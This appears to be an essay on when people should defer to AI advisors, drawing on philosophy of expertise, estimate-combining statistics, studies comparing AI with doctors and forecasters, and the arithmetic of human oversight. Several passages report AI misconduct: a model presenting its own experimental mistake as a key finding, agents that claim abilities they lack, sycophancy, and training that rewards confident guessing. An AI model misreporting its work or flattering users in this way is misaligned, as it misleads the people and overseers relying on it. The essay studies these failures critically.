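If a weather forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain, for example, your own probability should also be 60 percent. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that when you defer to her this way, you assume that she has all your information and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it.

Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" deserves deference because she has more information, and an "analyst expert" because she is better at judging what the information supports. If a database expert reasons no better than you do, you can get her information and do the reasoning yourself. That won't work with an analyst expert, because she would draw better conclusions from the same information, though you may still know something she doesn't.

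In Elga's example, you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives a 5 percent chance of rain. You shouldn't match her forecast, but you shouldn't ignore it either. Elga's solution is to treat her as a "guru", which means believing what she would believe if she knew what you know:

*P*(*H* | the advisor has probabilities *P*′) = *P*′(*H* | *X*)

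Suppose an AI gives a patient a 5 percent chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 19. The doctor has extra information *X*, a symptom the AI wasn't told about. The symptom is 10 times as common among people with the disease as among otherwise similar people without it. This raises the odds to 10 to 19, or a 34 percent chance, so the doctor should use that figure.

If the AI had already taken the symptom into account in reaching 34 percent, counting it again would give odds of 100 to 19, or 84 percent. Preemptionists warn about this mistake, which they call double counting. Jäger doubts that it is a general problem for their critics, citing Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief plus a good reason of your own supports a claim better than the belief alone. That can be true when the authority hasn't considered the reason, or has given only a yes or no. But when a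 well-calibrated probability already reflects the reason, the reason gives the claim no further support.

Elga's rule is hard to follow because you have to know how the advisor would respond to the new fact. Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński seems to have had good reasons that the instructor hadn't heard, but he couldn't tell whether they would have changed the instructor's mind. He followed the instructor. AI users can often avoid this problem by entering the missing fact and asking again, as Lange suggests.

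Matching an expert's probability also makes sense only if the expert is well calibrated. Illinois parolees broke parole less often than the state's table predicted, so a board that knew this should have lowered the table's figures. And Elga thinks we should rarely defer completely, even to an excellent advisor, because we can't be sure that the advisor is excellent. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that a forecaster is reliable, and would put the chance of rain at 20 percent if she weren't. If she says 80 percent, and this doesn't change how reliable you think she is, your probability should be 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20, or 77 percent.

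### How much weight a weaker judge deserves

For numerical estimates, such as how many days a patient will stay in the hospital, statistics gives a more exact answer. Suppose neither the doctor nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low overall. Let *s*ₕ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the doctor's errors, *s*ₐ the typical size of the AI's, and *r* the correlation between them. If she takes a weighted average of the two estimates and gives her own a weight of *w*, the variance of the error is:

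*w*²*s*ₕ² + (1 − *w*)²*s*ₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*ₐ*s*ₕ

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

*w* = (*s*ₐ² − *r* *s*ₐ*s*ₕ) / (*s*ₐ² + *s*ₕ² − 2*r* *s*ₐ*s*ₕ)

If the AI is typically off by one day and the doctor by two, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the doctor's estimate | Typical error of the average (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
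| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.89 |

If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, her estimate should get a weight of 0.2 in the average, even though her typical error is twice as large. Her errors sometimes cancel out the AI's, so the weighted average has a typical error 11 percent smaller than the AI's alone.

At a correlation of 0.5, her estimate should get no weight, because her error is in effect the AI's error plus some random error of her own. Preemption is exactly right in this case. The weight always reaches zero when the correlation equals *s*ₐ/*s*ₕ, so the further the doctor falls behind the AI in accuracy, the more independent her errors must be for her estimate to help.

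The weight in the last row is negative because, at a correlation of 0.8, the doctor tends to make the AI's mistakes in exaggerated form. If her estimate is three days longer than the AI's, both are probably too long, so the best estimate is shorter than either. Few people know the correlation well enough to rely on this, so ignoring the less accurate estimate is safer.

A weaker judge deserves weight only if they know something the better judge doesn't or make different mistakes. Many independent weak judges can together outweigh a strong one. Grundmann favors preemption but accepts that if 1,000 laypeople who are each slightly better than a coin toss independently get the same answer to a calculation, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. If each layperson is right 60 percent of the time, six are enough, provided they all agree and none has influenced the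 others.

### Following reliable rules

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout drew on the research on statistical rules to argue that we should judge ways of reasoning largely by their results. They held that good reasoning means using methods that are reliable in a wide range of situations, don't take too much effort and address problems that matter. They concluded that someone with a rule that has a better record than her own judgment should normally use the rule, even when she disagrees with it about a particular case. Bishop and Trout accepted that broken-leg cases exist but thought people far too often believe they have found one.

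Their argument exposes a weakness in the total-evidence view. A perfect reasoner would take everything into account, but experts weighed evidence badly in study after study. In the hospital example with unrelated errors, a doctor who gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2 is more accurate than the AI alone. Any weight above 0.4 makes her less accurate than the AI, and at 0.5 her typical error is 12 percent larger. If she can't be sure of staying below 0.4, she should adopt the AI's estimate.

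She can avoid this choice by writing down her estimate before seeing the AI's, then using a formula to combine the two with a fixed weight based on past results. Her evidence still counts, but how much it counts doesn't depend on her confidence that day. The records also provide the data needed to set the weight, which she couldn't get if she always saw the AI's estimate first.

### When the advice is absurd

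The standard test case for preemption comes from Zagzebski herself. In it, your doctor, who has always given you good advice, prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. If the doctor's judgment replaces all your reasons, you seem to have none left for refusing.

Zagzebski replies that you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because you trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than you trust your judgment of her. Lackey answers that this is still weighing evidence. She also asks how the advice could seem absurd to a patient who has set aside everything they know about pills.

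Grundmann answers Lackey's question by saying that the reasons are still in your mind and can make the advice feel wrong, even if you shouldn't use them to reject it. But he agrees with her that Zagzebski's reply fails. He compares your medical reasons to how an object looks under red light. Once you know about the light, the object's red appearance is no evidence that it is red, however vivid the color looks.

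Grundmann thinks that if a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can reject the advice only for reasons from outside medicine. For instance, you have never heard of anyone taking that many, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, you can reject the forecast using what you know about physics. Grundmann accepts that in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinions, it could be rational to believe the doctor.

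This concession seems unnecessary. Red light makes an object's appearance uninformative, but an expert's skill usually only makes your reasons redundant, because she has already considered them. An absurd answer suggests that this time she hasn't. If the chance that anyone needs 4,000 pills an hour is below one in a billion, and one prescription in 100,000 contains a slip that could produce such a number, then a slip is at least 10,000 times as likely as a correct prescription. You can conclude this and still trust the doctor about almost everything else.

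Grundmann is right that feeling absurd isn't enough to show that a claim is wrong, because some true claims feel absurd too. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to win a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. About 85 percent of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Mathematicians have proved this result and simulations confirm it, so it can't be explained as a slip.

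Checking for absurdity also doesn't catch wrong answers that look plausible. Lange thinks this is a particular problem with AI systems because they don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that a human expert might.

### When two advisors disagree

Lackey asks what a preemptionist, who is supposed to let an authority's belief replace her other reasons, should do when two authorities contradict each other. The preemptionist can't believe both, and choosing the better-supported belief means weighing evidence. She can reply that she may choose between the advisors by their track records, or by what most other experts think, without assessing the evidence on the subject. That works when one advisor is clearly better. If both are equally good, she has to combine their opinions, and preemption includes no rule for doing that.

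Averaging two advisors' probabilities conflicts with deferring fully to each of them. Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that you can't plan to match either forecaster's probability when you know only that one, and also plan to average the two whenever they differ, unless you are certain that they will agree. Schwarz explains why with a simple example. Suppose neither forecaster ever goes below 1 percent, and the first one says 1 percent. If you match her, your probability is 1 percent. But the second forecaster can't say less and may say more, so you expect the average to be above 1 percent. Your own probability should therefore already be above 1 percent, which conflicts with matching her.

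The right way to combine two forecasts depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose two advisors start from even odds and each reaches 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is separate, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If both used the same evidence in the same way, the answer is still 80 percent. Two AI systems that learned from much the same data may be closer to the second case, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

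### How to identify the better advisor

Deference does harm if people choose the wrong advisor. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who is right. Laypeople can often use such a check without knowing the subject. Grundmann points out that an astronomer predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing whether it has come back. A layperson who watches the sky can therefore check the accuracy of astronomers' predictions.

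When two advisors answer the same yes-or-no questions, only the cases where they disagree show who is more accurate. If they disagree 100 times and one of them is right 60 times, that is fairly good evidence that this advisor is better, because an advisor who was only equally good would be right at least that often only about 3 percent of the time.

When there are no outcomes to score an expert against, Lackey suggests considering how well the expert explains the subject, listens and answers questions. Someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly. This is a sensible way to find a good teacher, but a poor way to find an accurate forecaster unless experts who explain things more clearly are also more accurate. They may not be, since even explanations with random content have raised people's trust in AI.

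Someone can also go wrong by using standards that she learned from the people she is judging. Lackey points out that a person who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously conclude that their leaders are her best guide to the truth. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't in a better position to know, so they aren't authorities by his definition. He admits that this won't help people who pick the wrong leaders. Lange worries that AI could make the problem worse by shaping what its users see and believe. Having outsiders score an advisor's record would give some protection.

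### Advice that nobody can explain

Many AI systems give answers without reasons that a person can follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this need not rule out deference, because most people can't follow experts' reasoning either. People leave home when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, and they accept that a certain level of carbon monoxide is deadly without knowing why. A patient would need something like medical training to fully understand her doctor's reasoning. If opacity alone ruled out deference, people would have to stop deferring to doctors and engineers too. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and they may be able to establish its trustworthiness in other ways.

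A good track record can give us excellent reason to believe an answer without knowing how anyone reached it. But although a patient may be unable to follow her doctor's reasoning, other doctors can follow it, and they can look at the same scan and point out what the doctor missed. Lange notes that when experts don't spell out their reasons, their colleagues still have enough in common with them to reconstruct those reasons at least partly. Nobody can do this for some AI systems, so people lose a way of noticing that a case differs from those in the track record. They therefore need to test the system on more kinds of cases and keep testing it.

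A professional who passes on an advisor's answer may also need to explain it. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word, without having seen the test results. Even though the colleague is reliable and the diagnosis is correct, Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't flatly assert it, because an expert must be able to answer the patient's questions. A doctor relaying an unexplained AI diagnosis is in much the same position. She can truthfully say that a usually accurate system gave this result, but she shouldn't present it as her own finding.

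Opacity can also hide faults that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Ross warns that a system for hiring or lending might combine facts such as zip code and college in a way that amounts to judging people by race. An accurate system could still do this, so the people responsible for the system would have to check for it separately.

### What deference costs in understanding

Someone who adopts an expert's answer may be right without knowing why. Jäger describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, which includes knowing how strongly each reason supports a claim. He points out that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasons are sound and where they go wrong, rather than abandon those reasons and copy the answer.

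Grundmann replies that a layperson can first accept the expert's answer, then try to work out why it is true. Once she regularly reaches the same answers as the expert through her own reasoning, she counts as an expert too and can rely on that reasoning. This seems a good answer to the objection as long as people do try to understand, but many won't, because they already have the answer they wanted.

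Lackey points out that someone who has relied on one authority for years may have missed many chances to hear opposing views and gather evidence. If she then loses faith in the authority, she has little else to base her beliefs on.

Professionals face a similar risk of losing their skills. Lange thinks his approach reduces it, because users must stay alert for exceptions. But if they rarely have reason not to defer to the AI, they get little practice. Forming her own opinion first would help a doctor keep her skills, even if she then adopts the AI's answer every time.

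Grundmann considers an objection about the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot. If one had been slightly less reliable and had simply deferred to the other, their debates would have ended and philosophy would have been worse off. Grundmann answers that what it is rational to believe can differ from what is useful for inquiry. Williams and Foot also had arguments they hadn't yet shared, so the conditions for preemption weren't met. Jäger would add that a small advantage doesn't make anyone an authority. In his example, one person is right 80 percent of the time and the other 78 percent.

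### Moral questions

The case for deference is weaker on moral questions. McGrath argues that we have no independent check on moral expertise like the one we have for weather forecasts. Without one, it is hard to show that the advisor is right more often, which is the first step of the track-record argument. A good record on factual questions is not evidence of good moral judgment. For example, an AI may predict very accurately who will break parole without being able to judge how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one violation.

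Some moral deference is still reasonable. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that she is bad at recognizing sexist remarks and that a colleague is good at it. This person would do better to take the colleague's word than to weigh it against beliefs that may themselves be sexist. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that someone who suspects her judgment is biased may only talk herself out of good advice if she keeps deliberating. In both examples, the person knows of a weakness in her judgment, and perhaps has come to see in past cases that the advisor was right.

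Deferring in general is more dangerous. In another of Lackey's examples, a trusted pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann accepts that if the community were isolated from other moral opinions, its members should follow the pastor even though he is wrong. People can eventually check a forecast against the weather, but the members may never see an event that shows the pastor is wrong. Their own sense that the teaching is unjust may be the only sign of his error, so they have a strong reason to keep using their own judgment.

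Understanding also matters more when the question is moral. Someone who acts rightly only because an advisor told her to can't explain her reasons to the people she affects. Lackey's model of a good moral advisor is a hospital ethics consultant who sets out the issues, listens to the family's concerns and answers their questions. An AI could similarly point out a consideration that someone has overlooked or a conflict between two of her principles. She can judge such points herself without first deciding whether the AI is a moral authority.

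## How far the record on simple rules carries over to AI advisors

On factual questions, the main reason to defer to an advisor is evidence that the advisor is right more often. Statistical rules have almost a century of such evidence behind them, and it is tempting to count it in favor of AI too. The argument by analogy goes like this:

1. Statistical rules with proven accuracy have matched or beaten experts.
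2. Experts who resisted those rules were mostly making a mistake.
3. AI now beats experts at some tasks.
4. So experts who resist AI at those tasks are mostly making a mistake.

Statistical predictors have matched or beaten experts on tasks with recorded outcomes, though the two were often nearly tied. Some of the experts' resistance was reasonable, and the rest became a mistake only as evidence built up. An expert who doubts an AI today could be in the position of a clinician in 1954 or of one in 1996, when there was much more evidence, depending on how well anyone has tested the AI on her task.

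### Where AI now matches or beats experts

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, compared physicians with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models from late 2024. In its most realistic experiment, o1 and two senior physicians read the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who wrote them, and usually said they couldn't tell whether the author was a person or an AI. The table shows how often o1's and each physician's lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

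| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to the hospital | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission its lead was only two patients, which could easily be chance.

Both sides had the same text, so the test fairly compared how well they reasoned from a written record. But at work the two physicians would also have seen and heard the patients, so the result is weaker evidence about what would happen at the bedside. In another of the experiments, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

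The best AI systems have almost caught up with professional forecasters. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten still ranked above every individual bot. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring bot team was made up of the bots that finished at the top of the leaderboard. This selection may have slightly overstated the bots' skill, because some finish high by luck.

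AI does worse at open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

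An average like this leaves out work that AI has already taken over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the researchers dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. AI's performance on freelance projects is also weak but improving fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human evaluators judged the best model's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, up from a best result of 2.5 percent when the test first came out.

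AI beats experts at some diagnosis from written records, nearly ties with them at short-term forecasting, and does not beat them at most of the open-ended work in these tests. All three findings could soon be out of date.

### Which tasks have outcomes to score

In the old studies, researchers could tell whether experts or simple rules were more accurate by checking their predictions against outcomes, such as whether a man broke parole. Many of the questions people now ask AI have no such outcome to check against.

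| Task | What a tester can score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an event | Whether it happened | Most test questions cover only the next few months |
| Diagnosis | The diagnosis doctors finally reached | The final diagnosis can be wrong |
| Choosing a treatment | Agreement with a panel of experts, or the patient's recovery | Nobody sees how the patient would have done on another treatment |
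| Research or design work | An employer's or client's standard | Graders may disagree or miss errors |
| A one-off strategic choice | Very little | There is one outcome, often years later, and no similar cases |

Comparisons of AI and doctors on treatment decisions depend heavily on how the decisions are scored. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that diagnosis is largely pattern matching, which suits AI, while doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. But o1-preview had a median score of 89 percent on five cases about what to do next for a patient, while doctors in an earlier study scored 34 percent on the same cases.

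The two claims are easier to reconcile given that 25 physicians developed the cases and the scoring guide. A high score means that o1-preview recommended what the panel thought a good doctor would do. The score is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure whether patients recovered, and we can't use it to decide who is right when a doctor has a good reason to disagree with the panel.

### A track record belongs to one version

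Burgess's count stayed the same until someone rewrote it, so anyone who had tested it knew what they were using, but AI systems change with each release. When *Science* published the emergency results in April 2026, o1 was almost 17 months old and newer models had replaced it. Users may not know which version they have. Fezzi (2026) requested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for an experiment in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, and Google's system supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old name.

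Users also can't assume that a new version is better at their task. In October 2026 the leaders in Epoch's test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent. A month later Fable's successor scored 82 percent, but Astra's successor scored 65 percent, the same as Astra.

Human experts change as well. Hospitals hire new doctors and rarely measure their accuracy. Software is easier to retest. A hospital can run a new version on 500 stored cases overnight, but it could hardly ask its doctors to work through that many every few months.

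A retest on stored cases is informative only if the AI has not already learned how they turned out. Fezzi asked four models to forecast whether 675 past cancer trials had run to completion. Given one completed trial and one that had stopped early, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would rate the completed one as more likely to have finished about 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

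Part of this success came from the trial registry's count of how many patients actually joined, since a trial that stops early usually has fewer than planned. Opus 5.5 still scored 90 percent without that count. But the models could also identify many of the trials from memory. After Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number, they could still supply the exact registry number for 43 to 69 percent of the trials.

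Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose final status became public after the training data for GPT-5.5, one of the other models, ended. Opus 5.5 scored 72 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 65. The newer trials may have been harder to predict, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Opus 5.5 still showed some real skill, since its biggest lead over GPT-5.5 came on trials too recent to be in either model's training data. Testing a predictor on outcomes already in its data is the problem Meehl called "postdiction" in Burgess's study. It is harder to detect in a language model because nobody can easily list everything in the training data.

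Benchmarks, the standard tests that AI companies use to compare models, are even further from local outcomes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. People and formulas raise a similar problem, since employers choose people largely by exam results and credentials, and formulas can lose much of their accuracy in a new hospital. Employers have to score a person, a formula or an AI on their own cases to know whether it is accurate on them.

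### Advice that persuades

A risk score is a single number, so a clerk can count how often it is wrong. A chatbot may reply with two pages of facts, reasons and recommendations. Some parts may be right and others wrong, and good writing can make it hard to tell which are which.

In one of the Epoch tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Its report presented these failures as a key finding about the models, not as the result of its own mistake. A manager who read only the report could easily have believed it. Models in the November test also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check itself may not help.

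Owen and Bye (2026) describe another test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*. AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

Human experts can be persuasive and wrong too, as when two expert witnesses contradict each other. And users can ask an AI for a number, which makes its faults easier to see, including overconfidence that might pass for expertise in a written explanation. When Fezzi asked for probabilities, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered either 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have received for giving every trial the average completion rate.

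### Training that rewards the wrong thing

An AI model can behave as if it were trying to please people, because developers train it partly by rewarding answers that graders rate highly. This concern doesn't arise with a formula such as Burgess's parole count, which has no aims.

Suppose a grader gives 5 points to an honest "I can't tell from this". A confident wrong answer gets 8 points if the grader misses the error and 2 if the grader catches it. If the grader misses 60 percent of these errors, the wrong answer averages 5.6 points (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2). Training will then favor confident guessing over admitting doubt, although nobody intended this. The effect is strongest on hard questions, where graders miss the most errors and users most need a warning.

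According to research Fezzi cites, language models are overconfident for a similar reason, because the software that scores their answers during training gives confident answers higher scores. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* quotes a commentator on the emergency study who warned that models "can be sycophantic", meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear. He also thought the models were already helping patients and doctors.

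Experts respond to rewards too. A consultant who wants to be hired again has reason to flatter the client, and bail judges became more cautious just before an election. But flattery is easy to test for in an AI. A user can ask the same question in two separate conversations, hinting at opposite answers, and see whether the advice follows the hint. This test is harder to run on a human consultant, who would remember the first conversation.

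### One error repeated many times

Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 20 percent of patients with a certain illness, and their errors are unrelated. A patient who sees both will get two wrong answers only 4 percent of the time. Now suppose both doctors pass on the answer of the same AI, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. Each doctor makes half as many errors, but the patient gets two wrong answers 10 percent of the time. The two opinions always agree, so she can't detect an error by getting a second one.

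Getting a second opinion from another company's AI may help less than people expect. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test of how well AI agents apply company policies. When models from two companies failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, against a baseline of 30 percent. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so someone with less at stake should confirm its figures.

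Human experts share errors too, but to a lesser degree. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their errors are never completely unrelated. A parole table that a whole state uses also repeats its errors. Repetition can even help if someone is keeping records, because an error that 1,000 hospitals report is easy to notice. The developer can then correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 doctors.

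### Accuracy borrowed from clinicians

Even a high score on new local patients can mislead. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a medical AI's accuracy can come from the judgment of the clinicians it is supposed to help. Hospital records include what doctors did as well as how patients were. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood test for lactate. A model can learn that patients with a lactate order often turn out to have sepsis, and so predict sepsis from the doctor's suspicion.

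A small example shows how good such a model can look. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. Doctors become suspicious and order the test for 70 of these patients and for 90 of the other 900. A model flags everyone with a test order and looks at nothing else. If we pick one patient who will develop sepsis and one who won't, there are three possibilities:

- The model flags only the patient who will develop sepsis (0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent of the time).
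- The model treats both alike, so it has to guess and is right half the time (34 percent).
- The model flags only the wrong patient (0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent).

It therefore ranks the pair correctly 63 + 17 = 80 percent of the time, which would be a respectable result for a sepsis tool. But before a doctor orders the test, the model can't distinguish between patients, so it ranks pairs correctly only 50 percent of the time. It has no information that the doctors lack. If they came to trust it and waited for an alert before ordering tests, it would stop producing alerts.

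Something like this seems to have happened with the early version of Epic's sepsis tool, whose accuracy fell far short of the company's claims. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which the tool scored 0.62 when researchers counted all its predictions up to the time patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, it scored 0.47, about the same as guessing. In another study, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes, did almost as well as published models that used full health records.

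Standard checks can miss the problem. The model would pass a check for using information from the future, because the test order was already in the record when it made its prediction. A trial at another hospital might not reveal the problem either, because doctors there also order tests when they are worried.

Not every tool has this weakness. An updated version of Epic's tool scored between 0.82 and 0.92 overall, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Yang and colleagues caution that leaving out later predictions also changes which patients are in the test, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much a model relies on doctors' judgment. The o1 result is probably less affected too, since o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least of other doctors' thinking.

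Forecasting has a similar problem. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Some of the questions come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none clearly beat it. A bot that copied the price would look like an expert, but much of its apparent skill would come from the traders.

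Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that if an AI's forecasts are tied to market prices, they will move with the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells the work of human forecasters, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its point is correct for a bot that relies heavily on the price.

A model can legitimately use other people's judgment. Wittman's scale for predicting the results of shock therapy depended entirely on psychiatrists' ratings, and it beat the psychiatrists. But everyone knew where the ratings came from, and the hospital had to keep collecting them. The danger is that people will mistake a model for an independent advisor and stop supplying the judgment it depends on. A doctor also shouldn't become more confident because of an alert that only reflects her own decision to order a test.

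### Conditions for deference

The old studies justified following a rule because researchers had scored it against experts on cases of the same kind. An AI that has passed the same test deserves the same treatment, and the analogy with older rules adds little to its case. If nobody has tested the AI, the success of parole tables can't make up for that. The differences between rules and AI suggest six conditions, each of which an AI could fail:

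1. **Record.** On recent local cases of the same kind, it was more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide. The outcomes were not in its training data.
2. **Version.** The version in use is the one that passed the test.
3. **Information.** It was accurate with only the information available when people will need its answer, before experts have acted on their own suspicions.
4. **Confidence.** Its stated probabilities match how often the events happen.
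5. **Steadiness.** Its answer doesn't change when the user rewords the question or hints at a preferred answer.
6. **Shared errors.** Someone collects its errors from all users, and the costliest decisions also get a check that doesn't depend on the same model.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a sepsis score. For six months it runs the score hidden from staff, while doctors record their own estimates. The score and the doctors fall on opposite sides of the treatment cutoff for 200 patients, and the score is right about 130 of them. Two equally good predictors would almost never produce a gap that large. The score keeps the same advantage when the hospital counts only predictions made before the first test order, and its stated risks match the actual rates.

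The hospital also keeps the tested version and logs its errors. The score is steady because it is fixed, so everyone who enters the same data gets the same answer. Doctors there should normally adopt the score's risk estimate, even when a patient seems healthier to them, unless they know a strong and reliable fact that the score lacks. They still have to decide what to do about the risk. If the hospital starts testing every patient's lactate, a test order will no longer be a sign of suspicion, so the staff should check the score again.

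The owner of a small brewery might ask a chatbot whether to sell to a larger rival or borrow money to expand. Nobody has a set of similar decisions with known results, and she will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Her question also meets none of Recht's conditions for a rule to do well, which are a few possible answers, suitable data and a future that resembles the past. If the chatbot gives expansion an 80 percent chance of success, she can't check whether the plans it rates that way succeed 80 percent of the time.

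She can test whether the chatbot's advice stays the same when her tone changes. If it recommends selling when she sounds tired of the business and expanding when she sounds excited, it is only reflecting her mood. Consistent advice may still be wrong, and her competitors may be getting it too. An expansion that would be profitable for one brewery could ruin five if they all borrow to enter the same market.

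She therefore has no good reason to adopt the recommendation just because it came from the chatbot, but she can judge its arguments for herself, and some may raise points she had missed. She can also ask it for forecasts she can check later, such as whether interest rates will fall by June or whether a new competitor will open within the year. On short-term questions like these, the best bots together do about as well as professionals, but a single chatbot may do much worse. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best bots together almost tied with the professionals, while all 274 bots together finished 12 points behind.

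The owner's instinct has no track record on this decision either, nor does a consultant's unless the consultant has recorded how past advice turned out. The chatbot's lack of a record is a reason not to defer to it, but it isn't evidence that she would choose better without it.

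## Human oversight of systems that outperform their overseers

A hospital that adopts a sepsis score's estimates by default still needs people to watch over the score. Human oversight means people monitoring a system with the knowledge and authority to correct, restrict or stop it. It involves three tasks:

- **Case review:** checking individual outputs and correcting those that look wrong.
- **Monitoring:** tracking how the system performs across many cases.
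- **Direction:** deciding what the system is for, which mistakes matter most and whether to keep using it.

The evidence on overrides mainly counts against having people review individual cases. Reviewers override the system when they change its output, and most of the bail judges made the results worse by doing so. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict better than the system, because an auditor can wait to see what happens. Directing the system depends on what people value and on what monitoring finds.

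*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also argues that oversight needs several layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the model.

### The arithmetic of case review

Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. A reviewer who checks every output catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct outputs. The table compares her results with those she would get by sending every doubtful case for a further test that is always right.

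| | System alone | Reviewer changes outputs | Reviewer orders a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 495 | 0 |
| Errors in the end | 100 | 545 | 50 |
| Further tests | 0 | 0 | 545 |

Suppose a system errs in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its wrong outputs but also spoils 5% of its correct ones. She has skill, since she is 10 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. But because there are 99 times as many correct outputs, she fixes 50 errors and adds 495, raising the total from 100 to 545. To break even, she could spoil only about one correct output in 200. If the system improved until it erred in 10 cases, she would fix 5 errors and add about 500.

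Her doubts are still valuable if they lead to a test instead of a change to the system's output. About one test in 11 would find an error, which may justify a cheap blood test but not surgery. Changing the outputs directly could also be worthwhile if a missed error were at least 10 times as bad as a needless change.

Some regulators have encouraged needless overrides by treating disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of good oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance that decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an agency responds by expecting reviewers to change 5 percent of outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who finds every error would still have to change 400 correct outputs to meet the target.

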